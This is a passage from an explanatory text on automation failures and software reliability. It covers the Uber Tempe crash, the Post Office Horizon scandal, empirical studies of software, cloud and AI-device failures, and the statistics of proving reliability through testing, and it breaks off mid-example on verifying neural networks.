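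Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands from the two systems. After the crash, Uber fixed both problems by changing its radars' frequency and agreeing on priorities with Volvo. In Uber's simulation, its revised software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. That version improved both the labels and the rules, so the simulation does not show how much each change contributed.

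### A driver with little to do

The woman in the driver's seat had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding. Nothing blocked the view, and streetlights lit the road. In a later test, a police officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so the distance is weak evidence of when a driver would have noticed the pedestrian. Still, braking for a person in the road is a familiar response, and 2 to 4 seconds is more generous for that than four seconds is for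 diagnosing an aircraft fault.

Uber's instructions made the task harder than ordinary driving. An ordinary driver brakes on seeing a hazard, but Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they first had to decide whether the car would handle the hazard on its own. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People with long experience of a machine that seldom errs have little reason to keep checking it, an effect that experimenters have measured as *automation bias* and the related *automation complacency*.

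About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had given drivers a tablet that simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events. The remaining driver had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague beside her who would have noticed the television show.

The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and when they did, it was generally after someone reported a possible violation. Over about ten months, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore had evidence that drivers did not always watch the road, even though its software depended on them to do so.

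### Horizon and the missing money

The British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches in 1999. People who could see that a Horizon figure was wrong had to convince the Post Office, which believed the computer. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, who ran them as small businesses under contract. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office generally required them to make up the difference.

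One fault in Horizon was discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not move on when she pressed the key, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, for a total of £32,000. The smaller branch had received only £8,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short.

In this case she could work out what had happened because the entries were recent and identical. Other subpostmasters saw only an unexplained total. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, held the detailed records. Its staff could also remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Mr Justice Fraser established this in his 2019 High Court judgment in *Bates v Post Office*. He also found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely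 robust" and that its faults could cause false shortfalls.

Subpostmasters had no button in Horizon for disputing a shortfall. They had to accept the figure to begin the next accounting period, then call a helpline and hope someone would investigate. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew did not match their cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

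The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its report, on the harm to the victims and their compensation, in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

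### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then relied on the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

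That rule makes sense for a clock or a set of scales, because both sides can examine the device and a broken one usually gives more than one wrong reading. It worked badly for Horizon, because a defendant who needed evidence of a fault had to get it from the organisation prosecuting her. She often did not know which records existed, so she could not ask for the right ones.

A system that is reliable on average can still produce poor evidence against a particular person. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts, and a software fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. The system is right 99.99 percent of the time, but it creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. Investigators look only at branches with shortfalls. If theft causes another 14 a year, about half the people under suspicion are innocent. A court would need to know how often each cause produces a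 shortfall, which the system's overall accuracy does not show.

Changing the presumption would not have solved everything. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. A prosecutor that withholds evidence of faults could also give misleading assurances that a system works. But a rule requiring prosecutors to give an assurance would at least make someone check the fault records and answer for that assurance in court.

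In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began asking lawyers, software experts and the public how the presumption should change. If a new rule made prosecutors prove the reliability of every device, a routine drink-driving case could require a software expert, so the ministry suggested exempting evidence such as breathalyser readings and text messages. When the consultation closed that April, the presumption was still in force.

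A new rule would also have to suit learned systems. Proof that a program was running normally is weak evidence that a classifier was right about one person, as the wrong labels in Tempe show. More useful evidence would be the classifier's error rate on similar cases and a record of the input it received.

### When "human error" is a fair description

The four conditions separate these cases better than the label does:

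| Who was expected to intervene | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crew | Alarms and movement of the stabiliser, but no knowledge of MCAS | Seconds for each push | A general procedure, with no training on MCAS | Yes |
| Ethiopian crew | The FAA's procedure | Too little once speed had built up | Trained pilots, though the first officer was new to the 737 | Yes, but the wheel was too hard to turn |
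| Uber's driver | A clear view; no useful alert | 2 to 4 seconds if attentive | Yes | Yes |
| Subpostmasters | A total, without the records behind it | Until the end of the accounting period | Could check cash, but not software | No way to reject the figure |

Nobody can reasonably blame the subpostmasters for failing to correct a system whose records they could not see, so "human error" is a poor description of what happened to them. Some probably did make bookkeeping mistakes, and a few may have stolen. The government acknowledged that possibility in 2024, when Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland together.

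The pilots' role is harder to judge. The Indonesian report named nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarised it as treating Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without the other factors. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that a lack of proper pilot training was one of the nine. The best evidence that pilots could make a difference is the same aircraft's previous flight, when the crew met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit helped them, and their incomplete report of the problem left the next crew unprepared.

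American investigators made a similar argument about the Ethiopian crash. In comments on the final report, they agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. They may be right, but Boeing's analysis relied on the stronger claim that ordinary crews would almost always recover, and two of the three crews did not.

The case for holding the operator responsible is strongest in Tempe. Uber had trained her, she knew the rule against phones, and watching the road was her main job. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet before the crash, but her account did not match the records. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally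 liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Kroll and colleagues argue that investigators should generally assume that operators act in good faith and do their best with the information they have. That is a good starting point for the pilots, but not for someone watching television in a car moving at 44 mph. If operators faced no consequences for breaking a rule against this, more of them would probably do it, and people outside the car would bear the risk.

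Even if the driver was responsible, the design was still inadequate. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so there was roughly a one in three chance that she would be unprepared for a hazard at a random moment. Uber could have measured this from its recordings before it relied on drivers to cover the one-second delay. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. Boeing's redesign relied less on the pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, with too little force to overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls.

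## Studies that count many failures

Researchers collect large numbers of failures and sort them by cause to find out whether bad updates cause more failures than untested code or inattentive operators. The percentages they report depend heavily on where the cases came from and what they counted as a cause, so it is hard to compare conventional software with products that contain learned components.

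### Mishandled errors in distributed systems

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines. They took their cases from the databases where users report faults and developers record repairs. They randomly selected 198 serious failures from 2010 onwards, after excluding those that developers seemed to have found in their own tests. Two researchers examined each failure separately before agreeing on how to classify it.

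Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92 percent of these, the software correctly detected a minor error, but the code meant to handle that error caused the catastrophic failure. The Ariane 5 guidance unit and the UK flight plan program failed in much the same way.

Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 percent, the mistake was trivial: the code ignored the error or only logged it, shut down every machine in response to too broad a class of errors, or still contained a programmer's "TODO". In the other 23 percent, the logic was so wrong that any test that ran the code would have revealed it. Apparently no test ever ran that code, probably because it runs only when something else has gone wrong.

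The full set of 198 failures was less simple. About 77 percent needed more than one event to trigger them, usually in a particular order. In one case, a user uploaded a block of data, and the system queued it for copying as version 100. The user then added to the block, which made it version 101, but the queue still listed version 100. When an operator started a second machine to hold the copy, the first machine did not send it because the versions did not match, which left the data with no backup. Each step was routine, and a developer could have reproduced the failure with two machines. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures in the sample.

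The 58 percent figure comes from 48 cases, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and 21 of the 48 came from a single program, HBase. It is also a judgement made in hindsight. To check it, Yuan and colleagues wrote a tool that searches code for the trivial patterns and ran it on nine systems. It flagged 121 new faults and 379 bad practices, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of them. The patterns were therefore common in code already in use, though nobody knows how many would have caused an outage.

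### Outages that reached the news

A database of software faults mostly leaves out wrong settings, which users tend to discuss in forums instead. Yuan and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about what share of failures faulty code causes. News reports cover a wider range of causes. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used 1,247 news stories and public post-mortems to study 597 unplanned outages at 32 popular internet services between 2009 and 2015. They analysed the outages' length, causes and repairs to explain why services with so much backup equipment still fail.

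Their total is about 2.7 outages per service per year, which must be a minimum. According to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019), providers more often give little or no explanation of a failure than an open one, and some do not admit to outages at all. These gaps also affect the breakdown by cause, since a company may be more willing to explain a power cut than a mistake by its own staff.

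### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched all 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared with its recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall with a device as one event, which gave 182. They grouped the causes that manufacturers had reported:

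| Cause | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 60% |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 24% |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8% |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 7% |

About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, called 510(k). That route does not require manufacturers to test devices prospectively on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if manufacturers recalled 4 percent of the validated devices, they would recall about 10 percent of the others.

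A later analysis found a weaker link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The raw recall rates, 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for devices with one, were much like Lee's. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, devices with missing information about such studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the range of plausible values, 0.84 to 3.52, included no difference. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they are not independent tests.

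The strongest predictor of a recall in Ren's study was whether the product included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1 percent of software-only products. A scanner has parts that wear out, which may explain some of the gap. A company can also repair standalone software with an ordinary update, and Lee and colleagues note that their count excludes updates not labelled as recalls. Recall rates for AI-enabled devices may therefore reflect the hardware at least as much as the model.

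Of the 43 recalled devices, 12 had reports of usage problems, 11 of software problems and 10 of wrong or unexpected output. Ren and colleagues also conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but their data do not quite support this, because a report about a device does not necessarily describe why it was recalled. For comparison, they cite battery and software malfunctions as the main problems in pacemakers and defibrillators, and manufacturing and packaging problems as the more common ones in artificial knees.

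### Incidents inside Microsoft's AI services

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used records unavailable to outsiders to examine incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 in the services through which Microsoft offers models such as GPT-4 to customers. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and company policy kept them from publishing the number of cases. To study causes, they used only severe incidents for which engineers had written a detailed explanation. Two researchers labelled the cases independently in several rounds and reported the agreement from the best round, which was almost perfect.

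They sorted the incidents once by cause and once by main symptom:

| Cause | Share | | Symptom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | | Degraded performance | 49.8% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | | Failed deployment | 35.7% |
| Faulty code | 21.5% | | Invalid output | 14.5% |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% | | | |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | | | |

Infrastructure, configuration and code together caused 73 percent of the incidents, and all three also bring down services that contain no learned component. The list of causes has no entry for the model, so we can't conclude that the model caused the rest. Invalid output is a symptom and can have an ordinary cause, such as a worn-out processor that makes a sound model produce gibberish. About a quarter of the invalid outputs involved the filters that screen prompts and responses. The remaining invalid outputs, in which the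 response itself was poor, made up 10.7 percent of incidents, and the model was probably at fault in only some of them.

The researchers' selection of cases may also have excluded some of the model's errors. They needed a detailed explanation for each incident, and they report that unexpected outputs are hard to explain because hardware, settings, code and misuse can all produce them. If engineers never worked out why a model gave a bad answer, the incident was less likely to enter the sample.

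People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3 percent of the incidents in these AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in Microsoft's other cloud services. A fluent but false answer is much harder for a monitor to detect than a service that has stopped responding. Part of the gap may simply be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

### Databases built from public reports

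The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects public reports of alleged harm or near harm involving AI, which volunteers submit and editors review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, AIM, which uses language models to sort news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID held 1,460 incidents and that AIM held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm.

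Neither total is a count of separate failures. AIM groups articles over a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later can be counted as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID can undercount. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because two of the entries described whole products rather than single events.

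Both databases are also poor sources on causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that the AIID's cause fields are optional and that AIM does not explicitly record how a failure happened. News stories rarely contain enough detail to fill such fields, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes.

Researchers can read the reports and classify them again, but the result depends on which ones they keep. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from the AIID and another public repository, AIAAIC. The researchers retrieved 979 that seemed relevant, removed 29 duplicates and excluded 255 more, which left 695. They excluded some of the 255 because the harm had not arisen between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. The sample suits their purpose of listing the ways such interactions fail, but it cannot show what share of all AI failures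 these interactions account for.

### Why the percentages do not line up

Lee and colleagues classify 60 percent of medical device recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, and Chen and colleagues classify 14.5 percent of cloud service incidents as invalid output. These figures are not directly comparable. A diagnostic error could come from the model, a bad sensor or a mistake in converting units, and the recall categories do not separate these. Recalls and incidents also have different thresholds, since a slow answer counts as a severe incident for a cloud provider but would rarely lead a manufacturer to recall a scanner.

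| Study | One case is | Cases it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | A serious failure that developers confirmed | Wrong settings |
| Gunawi and colleagues | A publicly reported outage | Outages that companies kept quiet |
| Lee and colleagues | A recall paired with a device | Repairs by ordinary update |
| Chen and colleagues | A severe incident with a known cause | Bad answers that nobody reported or explained |

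Chen's and Yuan's figures for configuration are similar but not directly comparable. Configuration accounts for about a quarter of Chen's incidents, and 23 percent of Yuan's failures needed a configuration change to trigger them. Only 30 percent of those changes involved wrong settings, so wrong settings played a part in about 7 percent of all Yuan's failures. Most of the other changes were valid ones that switched on features, some of them rarely used. The 7 percent is probably too low as a general figure, because Yuan's source was meant for software faults. The best available estimate is that ordinary software, configuration and infrastructure cause most of the severe incidents that one large AI provider could explain. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI products in general.

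A more useful classification would record whether engineers had to change the model or its training data to fix the fault permanently. The first repair doesn't reliably show this. In Chen's study, faulty code caused 21.5 percent of incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6 percent of all incidents by changing code, because rolling back or adjusting a setting was faster.

### Failures that never enter the count

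Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half the cases got through each stage, only 1 in 64 would appear. A change at any one stage, such as journalists taking more interest in AI, could double the count even if the harm stayed the same.

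*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far press coverage can depart from a fuller record. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared these reports with the AIID's incidents involving autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, so one series explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the other. The AIID had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The two sources cover somewhat different events, since the AIID also includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, but those differences seem too small to explain such a weak correlation.

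Companies decide whether to disclose many of their failures, and some are better placed than others to notice them. Publicly traded manufacturers made 53 percent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more recalls because they sell more units and have larger departments to collect complaints. If so, some of the smaller firms' devices may have faults that nobody has found.

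Unrecognised model errors probably distort the comparison with conventional software most. Suppose that in one year a hospital's dose classifier crashes twice and labels 200 mistaken orders as correct. Staff report both crashes, because the screen goes blank, but recognise only 1 in 100 of the wrong labels, so the hospital's records contain two crashes and two model errors. An analyst would conclude that the model causes half the failures, when it causes 99 percent of them. To estimate how many errors staff missed, pharmacists would have to check a random sample of the orders that the classifier had passed.

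### A rising count and a falling rate

Even a complete count does not measure risk unless researchers also know how much people used the system. Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with autonomous vehicles in the United States, whose operators must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90 percent. Over the same period, the researchers estimate, the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million:

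- 2024: 537 ÷ 57 = 9.4 crashes per million miles
- 2025: 1,021 ÷ 187 = 5.5 crashes per million miles

The number of crashes nearly doubled, while the crash rate fell by about 42 percent. A newspaper could accurately report only the increase in crashes and leave readers believing the vehicles had become more dangerous.

The crash counts are fairly reliable, though two companies sometimes report the same crash. The mileage is much less certain because nobody published a total for 2025. The researchers started with one operator, Waymo, which had driven about 170 million miles in all by the end of that year. They scaled this up using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49 and 68 percent. The 2025 rate is about 7.5 crashes per million miles if the true share was 68 percent, and about 4.4 if it was 49 percent. The rate fell in either case, and would have stayed the same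 only if the vehicles had driven as few as about 108 million miles in 2025.

A lower rate does not prove that the driving software improved, since companies may have added miles on easier roads. Most of the reported crashes involved property damage rather than injury, so the figures provide little evidence about deaths.

Few other learned systems have a denominator even this good. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the number of products the FDA has cleared, but researchers don't know how many patients each one has assessed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares indexes of use and incidents for AI as a whole and finds that use is growing substantially faster. Its incident index mixes actual harm with thwarted misuse and lawsuits, and its usage index consists mostly of consumer activity. The ratio of incidents to use could therefore fall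 because AI products had become safer, or because many more people were using chatbots for low-risk tasks such as finding recipes.

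## How much testing and redundancy can prove

When a system has not failed yet, its owner may have only a record of trouble-free operation as evidence of its reliability, like the three months in which Microsoft's gateway fix did no visible harm. If certain assumptions hold, engineers can use reliability theory to calculate how much confidence such a record justifies, which is usually less than people expect.

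### Three divided by n

Suppose a system has the same small chance, p, of failing in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. Its chance of surviving one hour is 1 − p, and its chance of surviving n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−pn) when p is small. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give the observed clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies:

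exp(−pn) = 0.05

pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 hours, or one failure every 333 hours. The system may fail far less often than that, but the test cannot show it. AECL's 2,700 hours of Therac-25 use, even without a failure, would have supported only a claim of less than one failure in 900 hours.

The UK flight plan program processed more than 15 million plans in about five years before one of them stopped it. That record bounds the failure rate at one in 5 million plans, or about one failure every 20 months at the same rate of traffic. The failure was therefore quite consistent with the long clean record before it.

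The 95 percent means that a system with a rate worse than the bound would have passed the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound. If nearly all the systems that companies submit for testing are bad, many of those that pass will be bad systems that passed by luck.

For the most critical systems, the bound requires an impractical amount of testing. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours, a figure that formally excludes software faults. Supporting that figure by testing would take 3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten this to 342 years. The requirement is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out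 that it leaves about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a car would have to drive to support three different claims with 95 percent confidence:

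| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 percent better than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Only the first row assumes no deaths during testing. By the same method, a single death would raise its 275 million miles to about 435 million.

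Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove driverless cars safe through test driving before selling them. Driverless cars covered an estimated 187 million miles in the United States in 2025. At that pace, they would reach the smaller of the paper's mileage requirements for deaths, 275 million, in about 18 months, but would need about 60 years to reach the larger, 11 billion. Those miles also came from several companies whose software kept changing, so they don't amount to one test of one system. The mileage required for injuries and crashes was always within reach, so studies can show something about crashes years before they can show much about deaths.

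### Conditions for using the bound

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on assumptions that are often false, including that testing resembles operation. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that software's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. The software's clean record on Ariane 4 therefore gave no bound on its reliability on Ariane 5.

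The hours also have to be independent trials. A thousand hours on the same dry road give far less information than a thousand hours on randomly chosen roads, though both count as 1,000 in the formula. The months without failures before Microsoft's outage were weak evidence for the same reason.

The system also has to stay the same. If engineers repair a fault, they have a new program with no record, and the repair may have made things worse. To trust the repaired program as much as the old one, they would have to run it for a long time without a failure.

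Finally, testers have to notice every failure, so they need a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether an output was correct. Cheap computing lets them simulate enormous numbers of test cases, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) warned in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, that doubts about the simulator and the oracle then limit confidence more than the number of tests does.

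### Why fixing faults does not close the gap

Programs improve during testing as engineers remove the faults they find, and statisticians model this improvement and extrapolate from it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli tested this approach on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent at the first recorded stage to 0.08 percent after engineers had removed six faults.

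A control program that reads ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight requires a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If this seemingly rapid progress continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew about twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause one. They cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

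The argument has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, because they can be tested much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. This helps with a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may wait years for a real demand, but not with a flight computer, which already handles inputs about as fast as it can. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear guidelines assumed critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. Supporting that figure takes 3 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is laborious but feasible.

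### How much prior evidence can add

Engineers usually have evidence about a system before they test it, from its design, its development process and their experience with similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with test results. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no prior evidence who sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting another billion.

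A good development process may not provide enough prior confidence that a new system will meet its target. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their targets. With no other knowledge, the chance that the next one will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is too high for an airliner. Testing the system without seeing a failure would reduce that chance, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

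Other engineers later cited Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article as proof that nobody could claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in 2011. They had meant that each kind of evidence can support only a limited claim about reliability. The limits differ between a shutdown system with a few lines of code and a national air traffic network, and better evidence can shift them.

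*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculated how far prior evidence could change what road testing can show about the safety of self-driving cars. It used *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and the calculation makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs. For example, an assessor might be 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and want to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. The most pessimistic assumption is then that the car is either exactly 100 times safer than a human driver or slightly less safe than one.

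The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Every clean mile raises them slightly, because a safer car is more likely to complete it. With p as the human death rate per mile and ε as the rate of the 100-times-safer car, n clean miles multiply the odds by exp((p − ε)n):

exp((p − ε)n) = 19/9

n = ln(19/9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence has to raise the odds from 1-to-9 to 19-to-1, which takes 476 million miles, well above their figure.

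The method makes the source of the confidence explicit. In the favourable case, testing only about doubles the odds, and most of the confidence comes from the assessor's prior belief. The assessor starts out 90 percent sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, which is a strong belief to hold about an untested car. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the belief could rest on a simple backup, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is plausible for some failures, but the backup has to detect them. A hard dose limit in an infusion pump stops a tenfold overdose but allows a smaller one that is still wrong for the patient.

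A single death can also eliminate the saving. In another of their examples, the car had caused one death, and the method required 3.9 billion miles of driving to show that the car was more than twice as safe as human drivers.

### Evidence that expires

All these calculations are harder to apply when the system contains a learned component. To count failures, a tester needs the right answer for each input. No specification gives those answers for the dose classifier, so pharmacists have to provide them. If they mislabel one order in 1,000, a test that relies on their labels cannot establish an error rate of one in 10,000.

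Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a trained model's probability of failure as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so whether it fails depends only on which inputs it receives. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure rate can change even though the model has not.

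Suppose the classifier mislabels 0.1 percent of adults' orders and 5 percent of children's. If children make up 2 percent of patients, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 5 ≈ 0.2 percent. If the hospital closes another ward and the share of children rises to 20 percent, the error rate becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 ≈ 1.1 percent, more than five times as high. The hospital could not have predicted this from months of good results with the earlier patients. There is also no agreed measure of coverage that the hospital could have used to see how thinly its tests had sampled children.

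Updates weaken the evidence too, and Zhao and colleagues calculated by how much. Suppose the old version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles needed in the favourable example, and its maker now releases a new one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | About 19 million |
| 80 percent | About 170 million |

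If the maker is 80 percent confident that the new version is no less safe than the old one, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. The remaining 20 percent covers the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not, and no number of miles driven in the old version can reduce that doubt. The same figures apply if the maker moves an unchanged car to a new city and is 80 percent sure that the roads there are no more dangerous.

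For conventional software, engineers can sometimes justify 99 percent by showing that a change touches a few lines that nothing else depends on. They seldom have a comparable argument after retraining a model. A company that retrains every month may never finish testing a version before replacing it. It would do better to make its strongest claims about parts that stay the same, such as a written limit on the dose.

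### What a proof can cover

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof, rather than test runs, to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for it with two programs that calculate factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). They look almost identical, but one is written in OCaml and the other in Haskell. For 30, the Haskell program gives the correct 33-digit answer, while the OCaml program gives an 18-digit one because OCaml's ordinary integers have a maximum size, much like the one that Ariane's guidance unit exceeded. Testing every number up to 20 would not have revealed the error.

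Proofs have worked well on conventional software. Bernardi and colleagues report that proofs exposed a fault in the sorting routines of Java and Python, and that Airbus used a mathematically verified compiler that cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12 percent. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cautioned that a proof can contain a mistake, and that even a correct proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. A proof about the Ariane guidance software that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory would have been valid but useless. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

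Neural networks are mathematical functions, so engineers can prove things about them too. Suppose a tiny network has two units that turn negative numbers into zero, and it labels a dose x "mistaken" whenever its score is positive:

score = max(0, x − 2) − max(0, 3 − x)

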